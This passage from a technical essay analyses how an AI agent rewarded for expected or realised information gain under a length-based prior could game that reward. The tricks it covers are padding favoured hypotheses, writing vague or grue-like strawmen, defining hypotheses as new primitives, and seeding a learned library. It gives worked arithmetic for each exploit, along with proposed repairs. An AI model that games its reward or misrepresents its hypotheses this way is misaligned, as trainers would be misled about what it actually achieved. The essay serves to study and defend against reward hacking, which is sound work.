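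The catch-all also complicates an information reward because it makes no predictions, which leaves its term in the formula for p(y | x) undefined. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend computing ordinary updates within the explicit list and consulting the reserve only when a new hypothesis arrives. If the catch-all instead predicted every result with equal probability, an agent could earn an information reward without listing any rival hypotheses. For example, an agent with one hypothesis, a reserve of 0.1 and a yes-or-no experiment whose outcome its hypothesis predicts with certainty would have an expected gain of 0.186 bits.

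## Padded, terse and vague wording

The calculations so far took each hypothesis's length as given, but that length depends on how the agent words the hypothesis. Two texts can make the same predictions in every experiment even if one is ten times as long as the other, and a length prior then gives them very different credences.

The agent has more freedom to lengthen a text than to shorten it. In any stated language there is a shortest way of writing a hypothesis with given predictions, and the written length L(h) is only an upper bound on that minimum. An author can exceed the minimum by any amount, by repeating definitions, adding conditions that always hold or simply waffling. Going below it means changing the predictions or leaving more of the work to the interpreter, the program, person or model that turns the text into predictions. (Adding new primitives to the language would also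 lower it.)

Short descriptions are also scarce. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. This follows from the Kraft inequality, since each takes at least 2^-k of a total that cannot exceed one. Only about a million hypotheses can fit in 20 bits, so the agent can't shorten a strawman at will, but it can lengthen all the other hypotheses on the list.

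### Padding the serious hypotheses

Suppose the lengths in the running example are the shortest possible: 20 bits for the favourite A, 22 for the serious rival B and 26 for the strawman C. The trainer rewards expected information gain. The agent adds 6 bits of padding to A and 18 to B, so that A and C tie at 26 bits and B takes 40. Multiplying each weight by 2^40 gives 16,384 for A, 1 for B and 16,384 for C. The strawman now has almost half the credence, and the expected information gain from the experiment that tests it rises from 0.096 bits to about 1 bit.

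| Written lengths of A, B and C | Expected gain from testing C, in bits | Expected gain from testing B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 22, 26 | 0.096 | 0.717 |
| 26, 22, 26 | 0.310 | 0.503 |
| 26, 26, 26 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 26, 40, 26 | 1.000 | 0.0005 |

In the third row, the agent takes the easiest approach and pads every hypothesis to the length of its longest one. This makes the weights equal again, as if the trainer had never introduced a length prior. The padding can also be hard to notice. If each extra word adds 1.44 bits, as under the rule e^-length, the last row needs only about four extra words in A and twelve in B.

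The expected gain from a yes-or-no experiment can never exceed one bit, but the realised gain has no upper limit. Suppose only A predicts yes. If the result is yes, only A remains, and the reward is log₂(1/w(A)), where w(A) is A's credence before the experiment. With the original lengths, this is log₂(81/64) = 0.34 bits. If the agent first pads A by 10 bits, the relative weights of A, B and C become 1, 256 and 16, and the same result gives a reward of log₂ 273 = 8.09 bits. Each further bit of padding adds almost one bit to the reward, so 100 bits of padding would give 98.09 bits.

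This is a risk for the agent, because if A turns out to be false, the reward is 0.005 bits instead of the 2.25 bits it would have received without the padding. Padding still raises the expected reward whenever the agent gives A more than about a 22% chance of being right, which it presumably does, since A is its favourite.

Under expected gain, the same ten bits would hurt the agent by cutting the value of this experiment from 0.741 bits to 0.035. Rewarding expected gain encourages padding that brings the credences close to an even split, while rewarding realised gain encourages padding that makes the hypothesis the agent expects to survive look improbable. A trainer who looks only for padded rival hypotheses would miss the second kind. The agent need not understand this arithmetic, because training reinforces whatever wording happened to come before a high reward.

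### Short texts and well-informed interpreters

*Occam's Razor* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why the length of an English sentence is a poor measure of complexity. It quotes the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who once offered "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it" as the simplest explanation. Speakers use labels for concepts their listeners already know, so the sentence's length leaves out most of what "witch" means. Shortening the sentence to one made-up word wouldn't make the explanation simpler, because someone would have to tell the listener what the word meant.

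Yudkowsky's other example is lightning. "An angry agent threw it" is much quicker to say than Maxwell's equations, which most people need calculus to follow. But a program that simulates Maxwell's equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind. The angry agent is therefore the shorter explanation in English words but the longer one in program bits.

The word "it" in Heinlein's sentence also stands in for data that the speaker would have to spell out. To explain the sequence 0101010101, the speaker has to say that the witch made it come out as 0101010101. The data still take ten bits to send, and mentioning the witch only makes the message longer. The two-part code from the first section penalises this correctly, provided somebody honestly works out the probability that the witch hypothesis gave to the sequence.

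The complaint about English can be taken too far. People need a concept of anger anyway to live among others, and a language with short words for things that often matter has a sensible prior built in. If every hypothesis on a list relied equally on the interpreter's knowledge, the uncounted bits would also cancel when the weights are normalized. The danger is that an agent can prevent this by choosing strawmen that rely heavily on that knowledge and serious hypotheses that don't.

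Existing systems leave plenty of room for this. The prior that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use counts only the words of the English sentence, so the Python program that makes the predictions can be any size without lowering the hypothesis's prior probability. In their shopping task, a language model replaces the program, because the fit between a product and a customer's answers generally can't be written in Python. The hypothesis is just the name of a product, such as a shampoo, and nearly everything that connects the product to its buyer's likely answers is inside the model.

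Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, measured how much such an interpreter contributes. They gave language models explanations of a text classifier's behavior and asked them to predict its output on new texts. The classifier was right on half of these texts and wrong on the rest, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5 on average. With only a task description and the class names, the models already scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists in terms of teeth and dental degrees, while another gave a cluster of academic words that counted against the dentist class. The average score was 0.712 with either kind of explanation.

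Explanations helped more where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the models ignored them elsewhere. But the result is worrying for anyone who plans to have a language model read scientific hypotheses, because a model asked what a strawman predicts may give its own prediction instead. A useful control would be to have the model predict without any hypothesis, then see whether adding the hypothesis changes the answer. Hiding the names of the variables is less reliable. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral labels, the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which label stood for which class.

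### Vague hypotheses and hindsight

A terse hypothesis may still make definite predictions once somebody interprets it, but a vague one lets the interpreter choose the predictions. This becomes a serious problem if the interpreter has already seen the results.

Suppose hypothesis V is "the response depends on the conditions" and takes 18 bits. Hypothesis A takes 20 bits and gives a probability of 0.9 to a specific result in each of ten yes-or-no experiments. Nine of the ten results match A's predictions. V favours no particular results, so an honest reading gives each a probability of one half. A's total is then 24.69 bits against 28 for V, which puts A ahead by odds of about ten to one, as in the first section's example.

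Now suppose that a language model reads V alongside the results and judges that V implies them. It gives the data a probability of one, so V's total drops to 18 bits and V is ahead by about a hundred to one. But the model has copied the missing ten bits from the data into its reading of V, and a version of V that really made those predictions would have had to contain them. The model would also have judged that V implied the opposite results, so its probabilities for the possible outcomes add up to more than one.

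An agent could also write a vague hypothesis so that it will later be refuted. Suppose that before any data arrive, the vague hypothesis V has a credence of 0.8 and its rival A has 0.2. The next experiment gives a result that A predicted with certainty. If the interpreter decides that V implied the same result, the credences stay the same and the agent earns nothing. If the interpreter decides that V implied the opposite, A's credence rises to 1 and the agent earns log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. The agent therefore does best with wording that seems plausible before the experiment and refuted afterwards.

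Models produce vague hypotheses even without such an incentive. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) compares several ways of getting scientific hypotheses from language models, on a fairly small number of runs. Direct prompting was among the weakest methods on most measures. Its proposals were often striking but poorly constrained in feasibility, specificity or fit to the evidence. One response is to have another model grade the hypotheses. In the evaluation of *Mechanist* (2026), a system that proposes mechanisms behind the behaviour of AI models, GPT-5.6-sol scores each hypothesis for testability, that is, whether it makes a specific, falsifiable prediction that a feasible experiment could check. Such grades are useful for comparing systems, but an agent rewarded for high grades could learn to write hypotheses that only sound testable.

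Under a stricter rule, the agent submits each hypothesis with a program that takes a description of an experiment and returns a probability for every possible result. The trainer runs the program and stores the output before the experiment starts. Since the probabilities must add up to one, V can no longer fit every result. It must either make a definite prediction, which may fail, or assign a probability of one half to each result. If it assigns one half to each, the result that previously gave a reward of 2.32 bits moves the credences by only 0.07 bits.

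The trainer can also measure the length of this program instead of the sentence, which counts much of the content the sentence leaves out. If the agent later changes the program, the scoring rule should treat it as a new hypothesis and take its credence from the reserve for late hypotheses. Where no program can supply the probabilities, as with the shampoo, the interpreting model can still record its own in advance. This keeps hindsight from influencing them, but the model's knowledge still isn't counted.

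### How concisely models write when nobody pays them to pad

If honest models always wrote minimal hypotheses, a trainer could treat any excess as suspicious. The evidence suggests that they often don't.

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) invented small worlds in which, for example, every dropant is a gomper and David is a dropant. They removed some of the facts, gave a model observations that depended on the missing facts, and asked for hypotheses that would explain the observations. An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it also matched the simplest explanation. They also scored quality by dividing the average number of times each hypothesis helped to explain an observation by the same average for the simplest set. If the simplest set had three hypotheses with three uses each, and the model wrote five with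 an average of two uses, it scored 0.67.

All the models scored above 80% on both kinds of correctness when a single hypothesis was enough and the world had only one level of categories. Worlds with several missing facts and more levels were much harder, and many answers explained the observations but not in the simplest way. GPT-5.4 and o3 did best, but some of their answers had the same problem. The most common error at every level of difficulty was adding an unnecessary hypothesis. For example, after saying that every gomper is rainy, a model would add that every dropant is rainy. This already follows from the first hypothesis, so the answer is padded, though not deliberately.

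Training can reduce it somewhat. When Sun and Saparov fine-tuned a small model on their puzzles, its rate of strongly correct answers rose by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the difficulty.

The quality score was also tested against human judgment. Three annotators chose the best and most concise of three candidate explanations for each of 100 questions. The quality score picked the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length alone and an expected 33% for guessing. Length therefore carries some information about which explanation people prefer, but much less than the quality score does.

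Verbosity can also come from a missing idea. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, had GPT-4 state the rules it inferred about sets of coloured shapes. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's versions tended to be longer than a Bayesian program's best rules but fitted the examples equally well. For rules that compared objects with each other, it listed special cases. Where the true rule was "one of the smallest", GPT-4 gave large objects, medium triangles, and small rectangles or triangles, which accounted for only 35% of the labels. Editing this answer without changing its predictions could not have produced the short, correct rule.

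The evidence from programs is more encouraging. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes programs and a separate procedure keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The selected programs were often compact and worked on inputs much longer than the examples. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes programs that predict what people and artificial agents will do next. The more accurate programs tended to be shorter, even though length was not part of the score. Both methods select programs by how well they fit data, which may remove bloated ones, but untested hypotheses have not been through such a selection.

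None of these models had a reason to pad, but their ordinary careless wording would still be enough to distort a length prior. At 1.44 bits per word, two unnecessary words outweigh the two-bit difference between A and B.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest form

As the first section noted, no general procedure can find the length of the shortest text equivalent to a hypothesis written in a general-purpose language. The obvious solution, using that length instead of the length of what the agent wrote, is therefore not available in general for such languages.

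Suppose a 10,000-bit program could find the shortest description of any string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order, find the shortest description of each, and print the first string that needs more than a million bits. The second program would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

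A direct search, which runs every program shorter than the agent's and keeps those with the same output, fails for a related reason. Some of these programs never stop, and no general method can tell which. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the length of any working program that a model finds as an upper bound on the true minimum. Hypotheses are harder to compare because they have to agree on every possible experiment, not just on one output. Chan and Cotterell note that no procedure can decide this for programs in general, so they test agreement on a finite sample of inputs.

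Small languages are an exception. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) uses one in which a program is a list of one to five rules, each of which replaces one short string of letters with another. A rule that changes anything must match part of an input, and whatever it inserts must appear in an output. You can therefore find every one-rule program that fits a set of examples by trying to replace each short piece of the inputs with each short piece of the outputs, or with nothing. Six examples of six letters each give at most 8,190 candidates. If none of them fits and a two-rule program is known to work, the shortest program has exactly two rules.

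The method needs much more computation as the number of rules grows. Du's language has about 27 million possible one-rule programs, 7 × 10^14 with two rules and 10^37 with five. The examples narrow the search, but with two rules the search must also cover strings that the first rule creates and the second destroys.

### Repairs

A fixed compressor is the easiest repair. The trainer runs every hypothesis through a standard program such as gzip and counts the compressed bits. Gzip looks for repeated strings and common characters, so it removes most of the benefit of repeating a sentence. It doesn't detect paraphrases, redundant conditions or irrelevant remarks, so an agent could still pad safely with any text that doesn't repeat itself. Yoran and colleagues give the example of a 592-bit sequence of numbers with simple patterns, which a short program in their own small language reproduces in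 320 bits but gzip makes longer. Gzip also writes whole bytes, so the smallest difference it can register is eight bits, or a factor of 256 in credence.

A length cap limits the damage from padding but doesn't prevent it. With a cap of 26 bits, the agent in the example can earn at most log₂ 18 = 4.17 bits by padding A and confirming it, whereas without a cap it could earn any amount. But it can still restore equal weights by padding every hypothesis to the cap. A lower cap would rule out C and any true hypothesis of the same length, and would push the agent towards terse wording that relies on the interpreter to supply the content.

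Subtracting one bit of reward for every bit the agent writes would remove any gain from padding under either reward scheme, since an extra bit of text never raises the reward by more than one bit. But the penalty would far exceed the reward. The three hypotheses in the example take 68 bits and can earn an expected reward of 0.809, so the agent would do best to list as little as possible.

A better repair is to have an independent rewriter, with no share in the agent's reward, shorten every hypothesis. The rewriter is rewarded for each bit it removes without changing the predictions, and the scoring rule uses the shortest version found. Suppose the agent has padded A to 26 bits and B to 40, and the rewriter gets them down to 21 and 23, each one bit above its minimum. Testing C is then worth 0.165 bits, not far above the 0.096 for perfectly concise texts. Now suppose the trainer rewards realised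 gain and the agent pads only A, by 10 bits. If the rewriter gets A down to 21 bits, confirming it earns the agent 0.61 bits instead of 8.09, compared with 0.34 for the shortest text.

NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* describes a contest, run in connection with the machine-learning conference, to write the shortest correct Python programs for a well-known set of grid puzzles. In *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025), an entrant new to code golf describes setting a language model to shorten programs in a loop, and working on it with a team for three months. A rewriter for scientific hypotheses would presumably face the same open-ended search, so the trainer has to decide how much effort each hypothesis gets. Asking a model for the shortest program may not be enough. When Yoran and colleagues did this with models that are now old, GPT-4o's programs failed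 to reproduce real-world sequences 40% of the time, and some of the programs repeated the input in needlessly complicated ways.

Checking that a shortened hypothesis makes the same predictions needs as much care as shortening it. In one of Du's examples, a program first replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". The single rule that replaces "exa" with "azy" gives the same result, and it agrees with the longer program on five other examples, but the two programs differ on "wbawex". A rewriter that was rewarded for each bit it saved and had only the first six examples would submit the single rule, and the original hypothesis would get credit for the brevity of a different one.

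Small models do something similar without being rewarded for it. Du gave Qwen3-8B 120 sets of examples that a single rule could explain. For 67 of the sets, the model found a program that fitted the examples. In 60 of those cases, the program failed both of the further tests, which Du had designed so that every one-rule solution would fail.

The trainer should therefore choose the test experiments after the rewriter has submitted its version, so that the rewriter can't tailor the text to them. The tests should always include the experiment the agent proposes, because the reward depends on the predictions for it. If the short and long versions lead to different predictions for that experiment, the scoring rule should use the longer text.

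Uneven shortening is harder to deal with. If the rewriter simplifies strawmen well and serious hypotheses badly, it raises the strawmen's credence. An agent could encourage this by writing C plainly and hiding the padding in A behind a condition that always holds but is difficult to prove, such as an obscure mathematical identity. The rewriter can avoid some of these tricks by ignoring the agent's text and writing a new description from the predictions alone, but it would then have to rediscover the hypothesis, which may be difficult if the hypothesis is a good one.

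## The choice of language and primitives

A good rewriter shortens a padded hypothesis to nearly its shortest form in the reference language, which the trainer uses to measure length. The same predictions have a different shortest form in another language, so changing the reference language can change the credences without changing what the hypotheses predict.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, give figures for a case small enough to enumerate. Four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 ways of dividing objects into members and non-members of a category. A language with nine logical operators can express every one of these categories in at most eight symbols. If the only operator is NAND ("not both"), some categories need sixteen, and if the only operators are OR and NOT, some need thirty-five. The gap in bits is smaller, because each symbol takes more bits to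 encode in a language with more symbols.

The categories also grow by different amounts, which changes their ranking. "p or q" and "exactly one of p and q" are equally long in a language that has an operator for each. In the language with only OR and NOT, "p or q" still takes one operator, but "exactly one of p and q" becomes "not (not p or q) or not (p or not q)", which takes seven.

### How far two languages can disagree

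There is a limit to the disagreement between general-purpose languages, known as the invariance theorem. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x in language U. For two such languages U and V, there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof that moving from any machine V to a universal machine U lengthens the shortest program for a string x by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. The proof numbers all possible machines and defines U as a machine that reads a number i followed by a program q, then does whatever machine i would do with q. If V is machine i, putting i in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U. U has to know where i ends, so if i takes n bits, one can write n ones, a zero and then i itself, which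 takes 2n + 1 bits. K_U(x) is therefore at most K_V(x) + 2n + 1. If V can simulate U in the same way, the argument also works in the other direction.

In practice the extra term is the length of an interpreter. Any Python program becomes a Lisp program if you put a Python interpreter written in Lisp in front of it.

The theorem requires slightly more of a machine than the ability to run every program. Bédard's counterexample is a machine that can simulate all the others but requires their programs to be written in tally marks. A 20-bit program then takes more than a million marks and a 21-bit program takes twice as many, so no constant bounds the difference in length.

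The constant matters when hypotheses are short. Bédard calls it irrelevant for long enough strings, which is fair for strings of millions of bits, but an agent's list may hold three hypotheses of twenty-odd bits each. If every length can shift by c in either direction, the difference between two lengths can shift by 2c, and the odds by a factor of 2^(2c). In the running example, the favourite A takes 20 bits and the strawman C takes 26, so a constant of three bits could make both 23 bits long. Interpreters for real programming languages take thousands of bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a list like this.

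Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of universal machine matters for short sequences of data. For any such sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They suggest putting prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the sequence is never short. This should help against hypotheses that contradict established results. It helps less in choosing between hypotheses that agree about everything observed so far, which are often the ones worth testing by experiment.

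### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of this problem in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Most people would say the first hypothesis is simpler.

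Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, translates the puzzle into bits. After ten zeros, should we expect another zero or a one? A Python program that prints zeros forever needs two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and a second loop. With one space for each level of indentation, Neth's two programs take 21 and 65 characters. At eight bits per character, the prior favours endless zeros by a factor of 2^352. (Neth offers the programs as toy examples and doesn't claim they are the shortest.)

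But that advantage comes from Python. If we attach a device to an ordinary universal machine and the device flips every bit of output after the tenth, the short program that used to print zeros forever now prints ten zeros followed by ones. The new machine can still produce everything the old one could, but endless zeros now require the longer program, which uses a counter to print ten zeros and then ones, which the device turns back into zeros. Neth calls such machines "gruesome".

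Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words you start with. "Grue" looks more complicated to English speakers because its definition refers to when someone observed the emerald. Let "bleen" mean blue if already observed and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" more complicated.

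A grue-like hypothesis is an ideal strawman for an agent that wants easy refutations. The scoring rule can use earlier results to lower the credence of "no effect", but a grue-like hypothesis fits all earlier results by construction. The next observation refutes it, and the agent can then write another with a later date.

Only the length prior prevents the agent from earning large information gains from unsurprising observations. Suppose "green" takes 20 bits, "grue" takes 26, and there are no other hypotheses. One more green emerald that rules out "grue" yields log₂(65/64) = 0.022 bits of information gain. In a language with the lengths swapped, it yields log₂ 65 = 6.02 bits, and the agent could gain a similar amount in every round. An ordinary language keeps the gain small, as the trainer wants, so the agent has a good reason to change the language.

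### Turning a hypothesis into a primitive

An agent that can add a primitive to the reference language can favour a hypothesis without replacing the whole language. If the language has 16 primitives, each symbol takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a ten-symbol hypothesis takes 40 bits, leaving aside the stop symbol. If the agent then declares that entire hypothesis to be the seventeenth primitive, each symbol takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, but the hypothesis is only one symbol long. It is now 35.91 bits shorter, which raises its weight before normalisation by a factor of about 6.5 × 10^10. Its odds relative to a ten-symbol rival rise even more, by a factor of 17^9 or about 1.2 × 10^11, because each of the rival's symbols now takes slightly more bits.

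Suppose the new primitive is a strawman, C, and the ten-symbol rival is the agent's favourite, A. With only these two on the list, each had a credence of one half before the declaration, and refuting C yielded 1 bit. After the declaration, C has almost all the credence, and refuting it yields 36.8 bits.

If the trainer rewards expected gain instead, the agent does better by making every hypothesis on its list a primitive. Each hypothesis is then one symbol long, so they all get equal weight. Padding can also make the weights equal.

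Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural universal machine, the shortest program for s almost certainly takes about a million bits. A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and if its input is a 1 followed by a program for the first machine, it runs that program. On the second machine, s takes one bit and has a prior probability above one half. Every other string takes only one bit more than before, so the change is hardly detectable from the rest of the language.

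Rathmanner and Hutter call such machines a philosophical nuisance that arises only in specially designed examples, since building one requires knowing s beforehand. A rewarded agent knows s beforehand, because it can write the hypothesis and the primitive together.

Code golfers, who compete to write the shortest program for a task, have already had to deal with this. Esolang's *MetaGolfScript* describes a family of languages invented to win such contests with empty programs. In MetaGolfScript-N, any non-empty program does what it would do in GolfScript, an existing code golf language, while the empty program does what the Nth possible GolfScript program does. To print "Hello, World!" with an empty program, you choose N = 209180605381204854470575573749277224. That number takes 118 bits to write, and the GolfScript program it stands for takes 15 bytes, or 120 bits, so the information in the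 program has moved into the name of the language.

At least one code-golf site has banned the technique, according to Esolang, and many others don't accept arbitrary languages. A list of loopholes on Codidact, a question-and-answer site with a code-golf section, includes a smaller version of the technique. In its example, a C program consists only of the word "hello", and the real code is in a macro that the entrant hasn't counted.

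A trainer could count the language's name toward a hypothesis's length instead of banning any languages. If the agent may choose among eight established languages, it starts each hypothesis with three bits that identify the language. A hypothesis then needs at most three bits more than its length in the language that suits it best, though this applies to strawmen as well as to serious hypotheses. MetaGolfScript would bring no benefit under this rule, because the agent would have to write out N.

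### Who pays for a definition

The same principle applies to primitives. The agent may introduce any term, as long as it defines the term in the original language and the definition counts towards the length. In the example, the definition takes ten symbols, or 40 bits. The table shows how introducing the term changes the length of a hypothesis that uses the ten-symbol expression once or several times, leaving out the rest of the hypothesis's text.

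| Uses of the expression | Written out each time, in bits | New primitive, definition free | New primitive, definition charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.09 | 44.09 |
| 2 | 80 | 8.17 | 48.17 |
| 5 | 200 | 20.44 | 60.44 |

When a hypothesis's length includes the definitions of its primitives, a primitive used once makes it about four bits longer, so the agent no longer gains by adding a primitive for a single use. From the second use onwards the primitive saves bits, as it should, because a hypothesis that applies one idea in five places is simpler than one with five unrelated ideas.

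The trainer also has to decide which hypotheses to charge. It might seem natural to treat the definitions as a shared library and add its cost to the length of every hypothesis on the list. But a cost that every hypothesis bears cancels when the scoring rule normalises the weights, so the agent pays nothing for the definitions. Here are the four ways of counting for A and C, after the agent has made C a primitive in all but the first row:

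| Accounting | Length of A, in bits | Length of C, in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new primitive | 40 | 40 | even |
| Definition free | 40.87 | 4.09 | 1.2 × 10^11 to 1 for C |
| Definition charged to every hypothesis | 80.87 | 44.09 | 1.2 × 10^11 to 1 for C |
| Definition charged to the hypotheses that use it | 40.87 | 44.09 | 9.3 to 1 for A |

The description length of each hypothesis must therefore include the definitions it uses and any definitions those depend on. Otherwise the agent could define C in two stages and have only the second counted.

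If several hypotheses use the same definition, its full length should count toward each of them. If the length were divided among them, the agent could add nineteen dummy hypotheses that mention C's definition, and only 2 of the definition's 40 bits would count toward C. Counting the full length does not change the odds between serious hypotheses that share a concept, because it adds the same number of bits to each.

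Definitions that no hypothesis uses can also distort the prior. Under this rule, their length isn't counted against any hypothesis, but they increase the number of bits needed for every symbol. If the agent adds 240 useless primitives to the original 16, each symbol takes 8 bits instead of 4, and a hypothesis one symbol longer than its rival has its odds divided by 256 instead of 16. An agent rewarded for realised gain could use this to make a long, favoured hypothesis look improbable just before confirming it.

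To prevent this, the trainer can treat every hypothesis as a self-contained text, with its own definitions followed by its claim, written using only the 16 original primitives and those defined in that text. No hypothesis can then change the length of another. In the example, A goes back to 40 bits, C stays at 44.09, and the odds in favour of A are 17 to 1.

### Libraries learned from use

Counting every definition toward a hypothesis's length has a drawback when the original language lacks a concept that scientists have used successfully for a century. The definition lengthens every hypothesis that relies on the concept, so each one looks less credible than a crude hypothesis that doesn't use it. One solution is to add to the reference language the concepts that have shortened the solutions to many earlier problems.

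The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, designed to solve problems by writing programs. It alternates between searching for programs that solve a set of tasks and looking for expressions that recur in the solutions. It also trains a neural network on random programs written in its current language, which makes the next search faster. An expression enters the library if it reduces

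L(library) + Σ L(program | library), summing over all the solutions

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) adapts the same objective to descriptions of events. In the example with 16 primitives, the ten-symbol expression takes 40 bits to define. The definition saves 35.91 bits each time a solution uses the expression, but adds 0.087 bits to every other symbol. If the solutions contain 1,000 other symbols, it adds 127.5 bits in total, so the expression has to occur at least four times to shorten the total description.

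A total like this should include the library's description length because it is used to compare different libraries. Adding the length of one shared library to every hypothesis on a list would not change how the hypotheses compare.

A learned library can make programs much shorter. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest element, then its nth largest, and finally to sort it. The sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with the initial primitives. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the program in the initial primitives would take more than 10^72 years. In another experiment, they gave the system arithmetic, some general operations on lists, and numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It learned vector algebra first,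 and then a general inverse-square law that made both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force short to state.

This is good evidence that reuse can lead to a sensible scientific vocabulary. Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that added whole solutions to the library, as an agent does when it turns a hypothesis into a primitive. The full system solved more held-out tasks than these versions in every domain.

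Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, go further with a system that learns the primitives from raw observations. It receives pairs of situations, before and after a hidden sequence of operations. A neural network represents the change in each pair as a series of steps, each chosen from a fixed stock of initially meaningless symbols. A second network learns what each symbol does. In one task, an object moves around a ten-by-ten grid, and training includes a third of the possible combinations of up to three moves. Baek and colleagues inferred a program from one pair and tested it from another starting position. The system scored 0.933 on combinations it had never seen and 0.845 on longer sequences. A comparison system with a single symbol for each whole transformation scored 0.983 on familiar combinations and zero on new ones.

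To choose the number of steps, k, the system minimises λ^k times the prediction error. If λ is 1.2, a one-step explanation beats a three-step one unless its error is more than 1.44 times as large. In a version with 36 symbols, this setting reduced the match between the learned primitives and the true ones from 1.000 to 0.213, and the score on new combinations from 0.976 to 0.160. The system had learned compound moves, such as left-then-down, as single steps.

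This is probably because the rule penalises steps but not definitions. A symbol that means "left, then down" adds the same penalty as one that means "left", so a strong preference for short programs becomes a preference for long definitions. The same experiment casts some doubt on how much the length penalty contributes. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at 0.8 the rule favours longer programs, yet at both values the programs had about the right number of steps. The requirement that every intermediate state correspond to a possible observation seems to have mattered far more. Without it, the match with the true primitives was 0.002.

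Neither system gains from learning a bad library, because its tasks come from outside and it isn't rewarded for what the library makes short. An agent rewarded for its own hypotheses can gain from one. If the library learns from those hypotheses, the agent can mention C in four throwaway entries, which is enough to add C to the library in the example above, and from the next round on C takes 4.09 bits. Learning only from hypotheses that have survived an experiment is safer, but the agent could still attach a harmless mention of C to a hypothesis it expects to survive.

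A trainer can avoid this by learning the library from problems and solutions that the agent did not write, then freezing it before scoring begins. The agent can still define new concepts, but each definition adds to the description length of every hypothesis that uses it.

### The search for a natural machine

Someone still has to choose the original language. If one universal machine were mathematically the natural choice, the trainer could use it without being accused of favouring particular hypotheses.

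Rathmanner and Hutter consider using the assembly language of an ordinary processor, which they regard as fairly unbiased. A language with a million random digits built in would gain nothing, because those digits would reappear once you translated the program into assembly. They also discuss a more formal criterion, under which a machine counts as natural if a short program can simulate it on an agreed reference machine. This criterion excludes the machine that prints s in one bit, but they acknowledge that it is circular, because the reference machine would itself have to be natural.

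Müller tried to avoid the circularity by weighting each machine according to how easily other machines simulate it. The machine that prints s in one bit can simulate the ordinary one by putting a 1 in front of each program, which adds only one bit. The ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate it in return, because those bits have to specify s. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, then a random walk from each machine to the ones it simulates should spend most of its time among the natural ones. Each step of the walk feeds the current machine a random bit. The machine then behaves on all further input like some other machine, and the walk moves to that one (avoiding any that are not universal). The long-run share of time at each machine would be that machine's probability, and averaging over the machines with these weights would give every string a probability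 that depends on no particular machine.

Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist. The proof constructs an infinite series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine M_i reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The walk continues along the series with probability 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk starting from M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. Long-run shares would require it to return with certainty. Müller compares the series to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly altered copies of itself.

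One can make the method work by restricting it to a smaller set of machines. In Müller's example, a particular string in the input resets every machine in the set to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But the probabilities then depend on which string and which machine one chose.

A second argument in the paper explains why the problem extends beyond one series. A computable renaming of the possible outputs gives each string another string's name and leaves none out. If any such renaming is applied to the output of every machine, the renamed machines simulate one another exactly as the originals did, so the two sets cannot be distinguished by their pattern of simulation. If the set contains all universal machines, renaming only shuffles it, and a string must have the same probability as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many of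 these, so each would need a probability of zero.

The device that flips every bit after the tenth is a renaming of this kind. Müller's argument therefore applies to grue, since comparing how easily machines simulate each other cannot show that Python is natural and its gruesome twin is not. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because people can always encode the same physical situation in different ways, such as listing gas particles' positions before or after their velocities. This wider conclusion is an interpretation, not a theorem, but it is hard to see how a purely mathematical criterion could avoid the problem.

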